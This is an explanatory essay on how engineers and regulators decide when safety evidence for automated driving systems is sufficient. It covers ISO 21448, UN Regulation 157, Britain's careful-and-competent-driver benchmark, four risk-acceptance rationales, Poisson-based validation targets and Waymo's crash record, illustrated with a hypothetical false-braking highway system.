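# How engineers decide when safety evidence is sufficient under performance-based standards

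## What performance-based safety standards ask for and what they leave open

A safety standard sets out the requirements that a product, or the organisation that makes it, must meet before the product counts as safe. A prescriptive standard lists the measures to carry out, so an inspector can check compliance item by item. A performance-based standard, which some engineers call goal-based, states the required safety result and leaves the developer to decide how to achieve it and how to prove that it has been achieved. Engineers working to a performance-based standard must therefore judge when they have enough evidence, and somebody else must agree with them.

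Both kinds of rule can appear in the same document. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering, acceleration and braking on motorways without further input from the driver. Paragraph 4.4 requires every approved vehicle to bear a legible, indelible mark close to its data plate, showing a circle around the letter E followed by the number of the country that granted the approval. An inspector can check the mark by looking at the vehicle, but cannot check compliance with paragraph 5.1.1 that way. It requires that the activated system "shall be free of unreasonable risks" for the people in the vehicle and other road users.

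A hypothetical manufacturer has built an automated highway driving system that keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the traffic ahead. The person in the driver's seat may do other things until the system signals a handover. Occasionally, the car brakes hard on an open road for no reason, even though every sensor, processor and brake works as designed. The driver behind has no reason to expect a sudden stop and may hit the car. After many test kilometres, simulations and software changes, the false braking has become rare. The engineers must now decide whether it is rare enough and how sure they are of its rate.

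### The safety case

Developers usually answer such questions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. "Assurance case" is the wider term for arguments about any property of a system, such as its security. The top of a safety case is a claim, a statement the developer wants others to accept. For the highway system, one claim might be that unnecessary hard braking creates no unreasonable risk of a rear-end collision on motorways. The evidence is material that anyone can inspect, such as logs from test drives, simulation results, records of design reviews and reports from cars already on the road. The argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim, often through smaller claims.

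The argument is easy to overlook because test results can seem sufficient on their own. Suppose the manufacturer's cars have driven for a thousand hours without braking falsely. This supports the claim only if the test routes resemble the roads customers will use, the test cars run the software the manufacturer will sell, and a thousand hours is long enough to detect such a rare event. Each of these conditions needs its own support. The qualification about use and environment also matters, because an argument that is sound for dry motorways may not hold in a snowstorm. Engineers call the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed an automated system its operational design domain.

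### Why ISO 21448 exists

ISO 21448 is the most important standard for the highway system. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit in performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour. The standard's first full edition appeared in June 2022 and replaced a preliminary specification from 2019.

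Carmakers already had a safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, which covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction might be a flipped memory cell, a corroded connector, or a programming error that makes the software depart from its specification. Engineers who apply ISO 26262 work out which malfunctions could hurt somebody, then design and test against them. This approach assumes that the intended function is itself safe, as ISO states in the newer standard. The assumption fails for a system that depends on a camera's view of the road. Even when the camera has no fault and the software runs exactly as written, the system can still report a shadow or a road sign as an obstacle, because its method for telling them apart has limits. ISO lists related causes, including poor robustness to changes in sensor input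 and unexpected results from decision-making algorithms, and notes that they are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

ISO keeps the two standards separate because the countermeasures differ, although it accepts that a reader could see a gap in a specification as a systematic fault already covered by ISO 26262. Checking code against its specification more carefully will not help when the specification itself caused the car to brake.

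ISO 21448 excludes, among other things, cybersecurity, deliberate abuse, and existing functions that engineers already have well-established and trusted methods to verify and validate, such as airbags and stability control. The last exclusion helps explain why the rest of the standard is so open. A committee can specify tests once long practice has shown engineers which tests catch which problems, but arguably it cannot yet do this for machine perception on public roads. A fixed list of tests could approve a car that met every item but still braked when it mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

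### From triggering condition to harm

ISO 21448 models how a fault-free system can injure someone. The model starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition of a driving scenario that activates a functional insufficiency. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency braking system on a highway misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead, and the car brakes "at X g for Y seconds". The triggering condition is whatever circumstance caused the misidentification, and the functional insufficiency is the low accuracy of the perception software.

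In the hypothetical car, the triggering condition might be low sun behind an overhead sign. It activates a weakness in the camera software, which reports a stationary vehicle where there is none. ISO calls such a wrong result from one component an output insufficiency. The planning software acts on the report, and the car brakes hard. This hazardous behaviour creates a hazard, a potential source of harm. On an empty road, nothing further happens. If another car is following closely, the hazard and the situation together make a hazardous event, which ends in harm if the driver behind cannot brake or steer away in time.

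Engineers can intervene at each link, and they might also measure how often the sun is behind a sign, how often the software then errs, how often another car is close behind, and how often its driver fails to react. The model also distinguishes two sources of the weakness. It is an insufficiency of specification if the specification never mentioned overhead signs, in which case engineers must first decide what the car should do. It is a performance insufficiency if the specification covers such signs but the camera cannot resolve them against the light. A better sensor or a restriction on use may fix that.

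Reasonably foreseeable misuse enters the model at two points. A driver who activates a highway function in a city may directly cause the hazardous behaviour, and ISO treats this as a potential triggering condition. A passenger who unbuckles a seat belt during automated driving does not cause the false braking but makes a collision worse, which ISO classes as indirect misuse.

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. Trying to work out its meaning from those definitions leads to circular reasoning. The researchers propose starting from harm and defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. This removes the circularity, but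 the manufacturer must still decide how hard and for how long the highway system has to brake before the braking counts as hazardous.

### What the clauses require

Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 describe the safety process. Developers first specify the function and its design (Clause 5). They identify hazards, evaluate the risk and set acceptance criteria, which define what counts as no unreasonable risk (Clause 6). They then look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce those hazards (Clause 7). If the system's response is not acceptable, they change the system, e.g. by improving a sensor, restricting the function or handing control back to the driver, and return to the specification with what they have learned (Clause 8). They plan verification and validation (Clause 9), then evaluate the system in known scenarios (Clause 10) and with regard to unknown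 ones (Clause 11). Clause 12 covers the overall evaluation and the release recommendation. Clause 13, which was not in the 2019 document, covers monitoring once customers are using the function.

This is a full programme of work, but it consists mostly of tasks and sets almost no thresholds. In standards, "shall" marks a binding requirement. Putze and colleagues found that each clause of ISO 21448 uses "shall" only in its "Objectives" subsection, and that the objectives are abstract. They also found that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 do not require developers to quantify risk, so a manufacturer may evaluate every risk in words.

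Under Clause 6, the highway system's engineers need to establish only whether the severity of a possible collision is zero and whether the people involved can generally control the situation. Hard braking in front of a close follower meets neither condition, so they must formulate an acceptance criterion. This first evaluation does not consider how often another car will be close behind. Under Clause 7, they analyse causes, relying mainly on expert knowledge, and must show that the residual risk, the risk left after all safety measures, is below the acceptance criterion and that no known scenario poses an unreasonable risk to specific road users. Under Clause 9, they set validation targets, which are values (often hours or kilometres of testing) used to argue that the criterion is met, and justify the effort they plan. ISO's sample entries, like its braking example, leave the numbers blank,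 as in one accident per "X km" or no hazardous behaviour in a "Y hour" endurance run.

The objectives are still binding, and developers must produce a set of documents, called work products, under every clause. Putze and colleagues point out that a company that chooses a numerical criterion for harm, such as a maximum probability per hour, must estimate the residual risk numerically to show that it meets the criterion. A competitor with a similar car may choose not to adopt a numerical criterion.

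Other standards leave less open. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where a failure could do harm) and controllability. The ratings combine into an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, and higher levels require stricter design and testing. ISO 21448 has no such levels. Putze and colleagues think this simpler scheme may be a step backwards and criticise the lack of a stated reason for it. One possible reason is that integrity levels regulate the effort that goes into preventing and controlling faults, and it is not obvious how much more of that effort would help a camera that has no faults to tell a sign from a lorry. Still, the levels give assessors something to hold a developer to, and ISO 21448 offers no substitute. Civil aviation guidance goes further and sets a numerical limit, requiring the rate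 of each catastrophic failure condition to stay below one in a billion per flight hour.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It lists many topics that the case must address but does not set a pass mark for safety. Putze and colleagues mention it only in passing, as one of the standards with many more "shall" statements than ISO 21448. The lists make a developer less likely to forget a topic, but whether the evidence on each topic is sufficient is still a matter of judgement.

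### How the open wording acquires legal force

ISO standards are voluntary, but regulators have tied the approval of automated vehicles to ISO 21448 or to the same idea of unreasonable risk. UN Regulation No. 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The first version covered speeds up to 60 km/h. The amendments of January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, so the regulation can now apply to systems like the hypothetical one.

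Annex 4 of the regulation defines "operational safety" in nearly the same way as SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, disturbances such as fog or low sun, and foreseeable misuse, where the system has no fault. It also defines "unreasonable risk" more definitely than ISO does. ISO 21448 defines it as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", with no indication of who judges. In Annex 4, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". However, a later paragraph of the same annex compares the system simply with manually driven vehicles, which is presumably an easier standard to meet because it includes less careful drivers.

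The manufacturer must submit documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risks. The approval authority then verifies, through "targeted spot checks and tests", that the argumentation is "strong enough" and that the manufacturer has implemented the design and processes it describes. The annex's list of definitions does not include "strong enough". The authority may assess test coverage and set minimum thresholds for it, but the annex leaves the choice of metrics and values open. The manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout the system's lifetime, even after approval.

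Putze and colleagues quote a requirement in the regulation that auditors and assessors "shall in particular be competent" in ISO 21448, among other things, and conclude that a safety case must comply with the standard to be approved. The quoted requirement supports a slightly weaker reading, because it concerns the assessor's competence and not the manufacturer's method, though a manufacturer would be unwise to give an assessor trained in ISO 21448 an argument that disregards it. The German ordinance on vehicles with autonomous driving functions (AFGBV) provides a more direct link. It requires a safety assessment in line with the state of the art, and according to Putze and colleagues, compliance with ISO 21448 is sufficient to meet that requirement. On their reading, a developer can meet the German requirement by following a standard that leaves the developer to set the criterion and argue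 that the evidence meets it.

Regulators have since extended this approach to driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is the company's own process for managing safety. According to the forum's records at GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March 2026 that the drafts deliberately relied more on those two elements and on in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

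ISO 21448 is under revision. DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project notice from the German standards institute, lists a start date of 14 October 2025 for the second edition. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) shows that the project had reached only the study of a working draft on 3 July 2026, with a scope worded exactly as in the first edition. A working draft still has to go through several rounds of comment and voting, so for now engineers and assessors are working with the 2022 text.

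## How the acceptable level of risk is set

Evidence can be sufficient only for a stated criterion. Suppose the highway system's false braking has caused one rear-end collision in 100 million test kilometres. That record strongly supports the claim that such collisions happen less than once in 10 million kilometres, but gives almost no support to the claim that they happen less than once in a billion. Somebody has to choose which rate the system must stay below before the engineers can decide whether they have tested enough.

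ISO 21448 expresses that choice as an acceptance criterion for the residual risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Putze and colleagues point out that ISO counts only harm to people, so a collision that damages two cars but hurts nobody does not count. The manufacturer may also set a separate limit for each level of severity, with a far lower limit for deaths than for bruises.

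The developer has a good deal of influence because it normally proposes the criterion, which an assessor or approval authority then accepts or disputes. The industry white paper *Safety First for Automated Driving* defines acceptable risk as risk that is acceptable to the company developing the vehicle and also meets legal and social criteria. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that such definitions seem to give developers "an outsized vote". The objection has some merit because developers benefit from a looser criterion, which means less testing and an earlier launch.

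Under ISO 21448, engineers set the criterion before they plan their tests, which offers some protection against fitting the criterion to the results. However, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) describes the process as iterative, because engineers return to the criteria as they learn more about what causes the hazards. An assessor would want to know why a criterion changed, and whether it changed after the test results came in.

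### Four rationales and their calculations

ISO 21448 names four rationales for an acceptance criterion, each comparing the system's risk with a different benchmark, and permits others. The following figures for the highway system are invented. The manufacturer has 100,000 cars on the road, and each covers 10,000 km a year in automated mode, for a total of a billion kilometres a year. Human drivers would have 100 rear-end collisions that injure someone over that distance. The system has 40 from ordinary causes, plus any from false braking. The manufacturer needs to know how many false-braking collisions a year are acceptable.

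Positive risk balance requires fewer harms with the system than without it. For example, if human drivers would have 100 collisions and the system already has 40 from other causes, false braking must cause fewer than 60 more. The white paper applies this rationale by requiring fewer crashes on average than an average human driver. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), positive risk balance has been gaining attention in automated driving, whereas the other three rationales come from older industries.

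GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as good as the existing one, so the limit depends on which existing system the manufacturer uses for comparison. Betschinske and colleagues suggest using the acceptance criteria of comparable, established systems. If the limit for an older motorway assistance system was 10 false-braking collisions per billion kilometres, the new system's limit is also 10. If the manufacturer instead compares the new system with human-driven traffic, the limit rises to 60, almost the same as under positive risk balance.

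MEM stands for minimum endogenous mortality, the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Under MEM, a new technology may add only a small fraction of that rate to anyone's risk of dying. If the lowest rate is one death per 10,000 people a year and the permitted fraction is a twentieth, the added risk may be at most one in 200,000 a year. Suppose one in 200 false-braking collisions kills the car's user. With 100 such collisions a year across the fleet, a user who travels 10,000 km a year has a one in 1,000 chance of being in one and a one in 200,000 chance of dying. MEM therefore permits 100 collisions a year from false braking alone, as many as human drivers would have from all causes. It limits the added risk to each person regardless of whether the technology prevents any harm. The limit also depends on which user the engineers consider, and falls to 25 collisions a year for someone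 who travels 40,000 km a year.

ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable". The manufacturer must keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost too much for what it achieves. Suppose false braking causes eight collisions a year, and a €2 million software change would halve that number, preventing 40 collisions over ten years at €50,000 each. If avoiding an injury collision is worth €200,000, the manufacturer has to make the change, even though eight is below every limit calculated so far. An extra sensor might then cost €50 million across the fleet and prevent another 20 collisions in ten years. At €2.5 million per collision, the manufacturer could reasonably decline to fit it. Someone still has to judge how far the cost must exceed the benefit before a refusal is reasonable.

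| Rationale | Limit or test in the example | 80 collisions a year | 30 a year | 8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | fewer than 60 | fails | passes | passes |
| GAMAB, against the older system | at most 10 | fails | fails | passes |
| MEM, for 10,000 km a year | at most 100 | passes | passes | passes |
| ALARP | no affordable improvement left | fails | fails | fails until the software changes |

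The same evidence from a manufacturer whose cars cause 30 collisions a year could therefore be sufficient under one rationale and insufficient under another. Unlike the other rationales, ALARP gives engineers a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met a fixed limit. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) uses it as the rule for when to stop looking for dangerous scenarios and improving the system. Used alone, ALARP would allow a high risk if every remedy were expensive, so it makes most sense combined with a maximum risk set by one of the other rationales.

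Setting the benchmark also requires data. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct ISO's example of unintended braking by an automatic emergency braking system. The developer divides the distance all vehicles travel in a year, M, by the number of rear-end collisions that year, A, to get the average distance between collisions, B = M/A. If a country's vehicles travel 500 billion kilometres and have 50,000 rear-end collisions in a year, B is 10 million kilometres, and the system may brake without cause no more than once in that distance. The developer uses the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, which makes the required distance longer. A safety factor above 1 can lengthen it further. Another factor, below 1, corrects for collisions in which the human driver in front had good reason to brake.

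Betschinske and colleagues read this example as a form of positive risk balance, because the system must not create more potential rear-end collisions than it could prevent. The comparison is strict because it counts every false braking as a collision, but lenient because it credits the system with preventing every rear-end collision, which emergency braking systems typically cannot do. More fundamentally, *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* notes that automated vehicles may behave differently from human drivers, so data on human driving may not reflect the situations these vehicles get into.

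### Criteria that do not count events

An acceptance criterion can also be qualitative. ISO gives the example of a lane-keeping assistance function that steers when it should not. The developer can compare how far the car deviates from its path with the effect of a crosswind gust. Drivers are used to correcting for gusts, so if the unwanted steering disturbs the car no more than a gust does, the developer can argue that drivers will be able to correct it too. The comparison limits how strongly the function may steer, and engineers can check that limit on a test track without first establishing how often the error occurs.

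The highway system's manufacturer could use a similar argument for mild false braking. When a driver lifts off the accelerator, the car slows a little, and the drivers behind deal with this on every journey. False braking that slows the car no more than that is arguably harmless. The same comparison would help the manufacturer decide how hard and for how long the car must brake before the braking counts as hazardous, which ISO does not specify. The comparison does not cover hard braking on an open road, so the manufacturer still needs another criterion for that.

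Such comparisons also depend on how ready the person in the driver's seat is to react. The wind comparison assumes a driver who is holding the wheel and watching the road. Someone using the highway system may be reading, so a steering error that an attentive driver would correct without thinking could take the car out of its lane.

### Averages and particular road users

Three of the four calculations above add up harm across a whole fleet, and that total can fall while one group becomes less safe. Suppose the highway system has 60 collisions a year, 20 of them caused by false braking, compared with 100 for human drivers, and each collision injures one person. Motorcyclists are injured in five of the human drivers' collisions. With the system, they are injured in two of the 40 ordinary collisions and in ten of the 20 caused by false braking, because a motorcycle is harder to control in a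 sudden stop. Their injuries rise from five to 12 while everyone else's fall from 95 to 48. The manufacturer has still met positive risk balance, although the added risk falls on people who never chose to use the system.

Betschinske and colleagues distinguish macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scenario. ISO 21448 addresses both. A system must meet the acceptance criterion and also pose no unreasonable risk to specific road users in any known scenario. The second requirement would cover the motorcyclists if the engineers had identified "motorcycle close behind during false braking" as a scenario. It doesn't protect people in scenarios nobody has thought of, and the engineers still have to decide when a risk to one group becomes unreasonable.

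A good average can also leave out harm that the statistics do not record. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article in Streetsblog USA, cites an insurance institute's finding that driverless taxis run by the American company Waymo were in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Crash counts do not include incidents in which taxis block cycle lanes, obstruct ambulances or pass stopped school buses. The article proposes requiring manufacturers to identify the situations in which ordinary driving rules do not work and demonstrate what the vehicle will do in each. The vehicle would then have to meet a set of separate conditions as well as achieve a good average.

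### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain is moving part of the decision from developers to the government. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The Act requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles and to have particular regard to it when applying the test. The statement must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It must also aim for a positive risk balance for the whole country, meaning that road safety in Great Britain is better with these vehicles than without them.

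The Department for Transport's consultation document *Automated vehicles* (2026) includes a draft that would require automated vehicles to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department regards this as a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also notes that the draft UN rules for driverless vehicles use the same benchmark. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had earlier considered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer overall than the average driver. Their respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about the rest.

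The number of collisions the highway system is allowed depends heavily on which drivers it is compared with. If careful and competent drivers would have 60 rear-end collisions per billion kilometres instead of 100, the system would be allowed only 20 from false braking in addition to its 40 others. The engineers would have to justify the figure of 60, but traffic statistics don't separate careful drivers from other drivers.

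In place of figures, the draft lists ten principles, most of which describe driving behaviour. Self-driving vehicles should

- obey traffic laws and the Highway Code;
- remain under control at all times;
- predict, detect and respond to hazards;
- adapt to road and weather conditions;
- behave predictably;
- improve road safety for all;
- interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
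- interact safely with the emergency services;
- drive themselves only within their design limits;
- take account of the territory where they operate.

False braking on an open motorway plainly conflicts with the principle of predictable behaviour, but the principle sets no limit on how often it can happen in a compliant vehicle.

The Department believes that an overall improvement in safety should not come at the expense of any group's safety, but under the sixth principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk" to a group. That wording seems to allow a proportionate increase, though it is unclear what that would mean. Clinch and Chamberlayne report that the law firm Stewarts, in its consultation response, wanted vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, instead of "seeking to" minimise it as in the draft. Stewarts also found the instruction to be "considerate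 around" vulnerable people weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver. Clinch and Chamberlayne's article takes no position on numerical targets.

### Arguments about leaving numbers out

Some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence, and some participants in its public workshops, wanted a numerical standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department rejects this because it says proving such a result would take large volumes of data, and British trials are too small to produce statistically significant conclusions in the short to medium term. It adds that a fair local benchmark is hard to set because collision rates vary between types of road and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision figures would also come too late, because the Secretary of State must decide on a vehicle before it has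 driven in large numbers. Assessors can, however, test its behaviour beforehand in simulation, on a track and on the road.

These are good reasons not to make a fleet's collision record a condition of entry, but they are weaker after authorisation, when the fleet will produce the data. The Act requires the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's performance every year, including whether both aims are being met. That assessment will need a benchmark for "better than it would otherwise be", so the government will eventually face the measurement problems. American experience suggests that these problems become manageable as fleets drive more miles. The Department cites research by Waymo, based on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, that found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, although it cautions that the result concerns one operator in another country.

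The draft also relies, without much support, on the Department's view that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers and road safety will improve. This is plausible for people, because an examiner who has watched someone drive well can assume a great deal about how that person will cope with a shadow or an overhead sign. Nobody can assume this about the highway system, which might drive impeccably through a long assessment and then brake for a shadow a month later. Observing how a vehicle normally behaves can miss rare failures that a rate would include.

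The Department for Transport (2026) reports similar complaints in its summary of the 80 responses to the call for evidence. Some respondents wanted clear thresholds, and some thought "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply. Others criticised the reliance on manufacturers' own safety cases without enough independent scrutiny. Another group doubted that anyone had a practical way to compare vehicles with human drivers on a large scale. They proposed judging the quality of the engineering before release and making statistical comparisons afterwards, as data accumulate. This seems the most workable approach, provided the government sets the benchmark for those comparisons before the results are known.

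Regulators can require measurement without setting collision targets. American regulators also want to define behavioural competencies, but with tests that measure performance. The aim is that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle meets the requirements, the head of the US road safety agency told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a human reference point and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition is more specific than the British phrase alone, but an assessor must still compare a machine with a person.

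The industry association techUK supports the British approach in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. It welcomes the use of behaviours instead of numerical targets and calls the standard demanding. It also asks for further guidance to clarify the statement, and for assessors to apply the principles flexibly and in context. These requests are in tension, since more flexibility makes it harder for a developer to predict what an assessor will accept.

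The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. By mid-October the government had announced no decision on the final text, which Parliament must approve before it takes effect.

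## How a risk criterion becomes an amount of testing

Suppose the highway system's manufacturer decides that false braking may seriously injure someone at most once in 100 million hours of automated driving, a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If its cars average 100 km/h, the fleet of 100,000 drives 10 million hours a year, so the limit allows one such injury every ten years. The limit defines how safe the cars must be, but a test team still needs to know how long to drive. Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 gives a worked example of turning an acceptance criterion into a validation target. The annex is guidance, so manufacturers may use another method. Putze and colleagues explain and criticise the annex's calculation.

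### From injuries to braking events

The annex's method is to count hazardous behaviour instead of harm. A false braking seriously injures someone only if another car is close behind, its driver cannot avoid a collision, and the collision is severe. The rate of serious injuries, A, is therefore the rate of false braking, R, multiplied by three probabilities:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(not controlled) × P(severe)

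If each probability is 0.1, one false braking in a thousand seriously injures someone. The acceptable rate of false braking is then R = 10⁻⁸ / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours.

Driving 100,000 hours without a false braking would not be enough to show this. The annex assumes that false brakings follow a Poisson distribution, which means that they occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The probability of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−Rt). For a car exactly at the limit, the probability of a clean run of 100,000 hours is 37 per cent. The engineers therefore choose t so that such a car would have only a small probability, 1 − α, of a clean run:

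e^(−Rt) = 1 − α, so t = −ln(1 − α) / R

Here α is the confidence level. At 95 per cent, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the engineers need about 300,000 hours without false braking. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would take 300 days. If the engineers counted serious injuries directly, they would put A in place of R, and the same cars would need more than 800 years to drive the required 300 million hours.

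The 95 per cent means that a car at the limit or worse would brake falsely at least once in at least 95 out of 100 such tests. It is not the probability that this car meets the limit, which also depends on what the engineers knew about the car before the test.

The target is sensitive to every input:

| Change to the example | Hours required |
|---|---|
| No change | 300,000 |
| 99 per cent confidence | 461,000 |
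| One false braking during the test | 474,000 |
| Two false brakings during the test | 630,000 |
| One of the three probabilities is 0.3 | 900,000 |
| Engineers count serious injuries directly | 300 million |

To find the test length that allows one false braking, engineers set the probability of at most one event, e^(−Rt)(1 + Rt), equal to 0.05, which gives Rt = 4.74. They should decide before the test how many events they will allow. If they plan for none, see one, and then extend the test to 474,000 hours, a car exactly at the limit has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5 to nearly 8 per cent.

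Good cars can also fail a zero-event test. A car that brakes falsely once in a million hours is ten times better than required, yet it has a one in four chance of braking falsely during the 300,000 hours. Manufacturers may therefore prefer a longer test that allows an event or two.

The decomposition reduces the required driving by a factor of a thousand, but that reduction depends on the three probabilities. If drivers behind fail to react three times as often as the engineers assumed, the required hours triple. That error increases the required hours more than two false brakings during the test would, and a test with no false brakings would not reveal it.

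Engineers can take the decomposition further, since ISO 21448 also lets them set validation targets for triggering conditions. Suppose low sun behind an overhead sign is the only cause of false braking, and the car encounters it once in 100 hours. To keep the false-braking rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the car may brake falsely in at most one encounter in a thousand. About 3,000 encounters without false braking would support that claim at 95 per cent confidence, and engineers can arrange many of them on a test track. But the encounters must vary as they do on real roads, because 3,000 passes under the same sign in the same light provide little more evidence than one pass.

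### What the annex's equation leaves out

Putze and colleagues also decompose risk but raise three objections to how the annex does it. One is that the annex conditions the probability of severe harm only on nobody having controlled the situation. A correct decomposition makes each probability conditional on everything earlier in the chain, including how the car behaved. An emergency stop at 130 km/h and a moderate slowdown do not cause equally severe collisions, so the manufacturer cannot use the same severity figure for both.

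The annex also treats one hazardous behaviour as the only source of the harm. In the researchers' example, ice plates falling from a lorry may hit an automated car that failed to recognise the danger and followed too closely, or one that began to swerve but was blocked by a vehicle in the next lane. Both sequences cause the same injury, so both count towards the same limit. If the highway system could cause serious rear-end collisions in two ways, the manufacturer might allot half of A to each. Each target would then double to 600,000 hours, although the same hours of driving could count towards both.

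Their remaining objection is that the annex takes the three probabilities from field data, as if the system did not affect them. A car is more likely to have a lorry in front of it if its automation works only in traffic jams, or if its route planner prefers motorways. If the highway system drives more slowly than the surrounding traffic, other cars will close up behind it more often than they do behind human drivers. The manufacturer must therefore measure these probabilities for its own system or justify using the field data.

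The researchers' corrected formula adds up every known combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The vertical bar means "given". The right-hand side is an upper bound because addition counts an occasion twice if two combinations occur together. If the bound is too loose, engineers can subtract the overlaps, but they must then estimate more quantities. A second version of the formula also includes a factor for the severity of the harm.

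An invented example with two triggering conditions shows why the correction matters:

| | Low sun behind a sign | Spray from a lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters per hour | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ |
| Probability that the car brakes hard | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| False brakings per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Probability of a close follower | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability of serious injury in that case | 0.01 | 0.03 |
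| Serious injuries per hour | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The car brakes falsely 7 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour in total, which is within the annex's limit of 10⁻⁵. But the false braking causes 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ serious injuries per hour, more than twice the criterion. Spray causes fewer false brakings than low sun but more injuries, because in this example the following cars are closer together and the road is wet.

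The corrected formula requires much more of the manufacturer. Putze and colleagues conclude that a single validation target is not enough, because every probability needs its own validation or a reason for omitting it. They leave how to obtain the probabilities to future research. The bound also holds only if the engineers have identified every combination that leads to the harm, so it cannot cover unknown scenarios.

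### The mileage problem and the robotaxi record

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) examined the direct way to show that automated vehicles are safe, which is to drive them until the absence of deaths and injuries is convincing. They found that the vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, and that the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to do so. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before vehicles went on sale, and that developers would need other methods.

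The zero-event formula gives a figure near the lower end of their range. Fortune (2016) reported 32,028 deaths on American roads in 2013, over about 3 trillion miles, or one death per 94 million miles. A fleet would have to drive three times as far, about 280 million miles, without a death to show at 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. If automated cars truly caused a fifth fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive roughly 5 billion miles to distinguish that improvement from chance. In a 2016 statement about the RAND study, Paddock said that the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

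Waymo has now driven nearly as far as that zero-death test would require, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, Waymo's rate was 0.01 and the benchmark was 0.21. Waymo had about three of these more serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate, a difference far too large to be chance. If the benchmark is sound, this is enough mileage to show that Waymo's service as a whole has lower rates of both outcomes than average human drivers.

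The results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, a reduction of 100 per cent from the human benchmark. But at the benchmark rate, a fleet would average only about two such crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo has driven there, and would have about a one in seven chance of having none.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. Using the 2013 national death rate as a benchmark, the requirement is 280 million miles with no deaths, or about 440 million with one. This is only a rough guide, because the national rate includes motorways and Waymo's figures do not. There has been at least one death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on the news site tucson.com, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September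 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit the rider. Crash rate comparisons include such deaths regardless of who was at fault.

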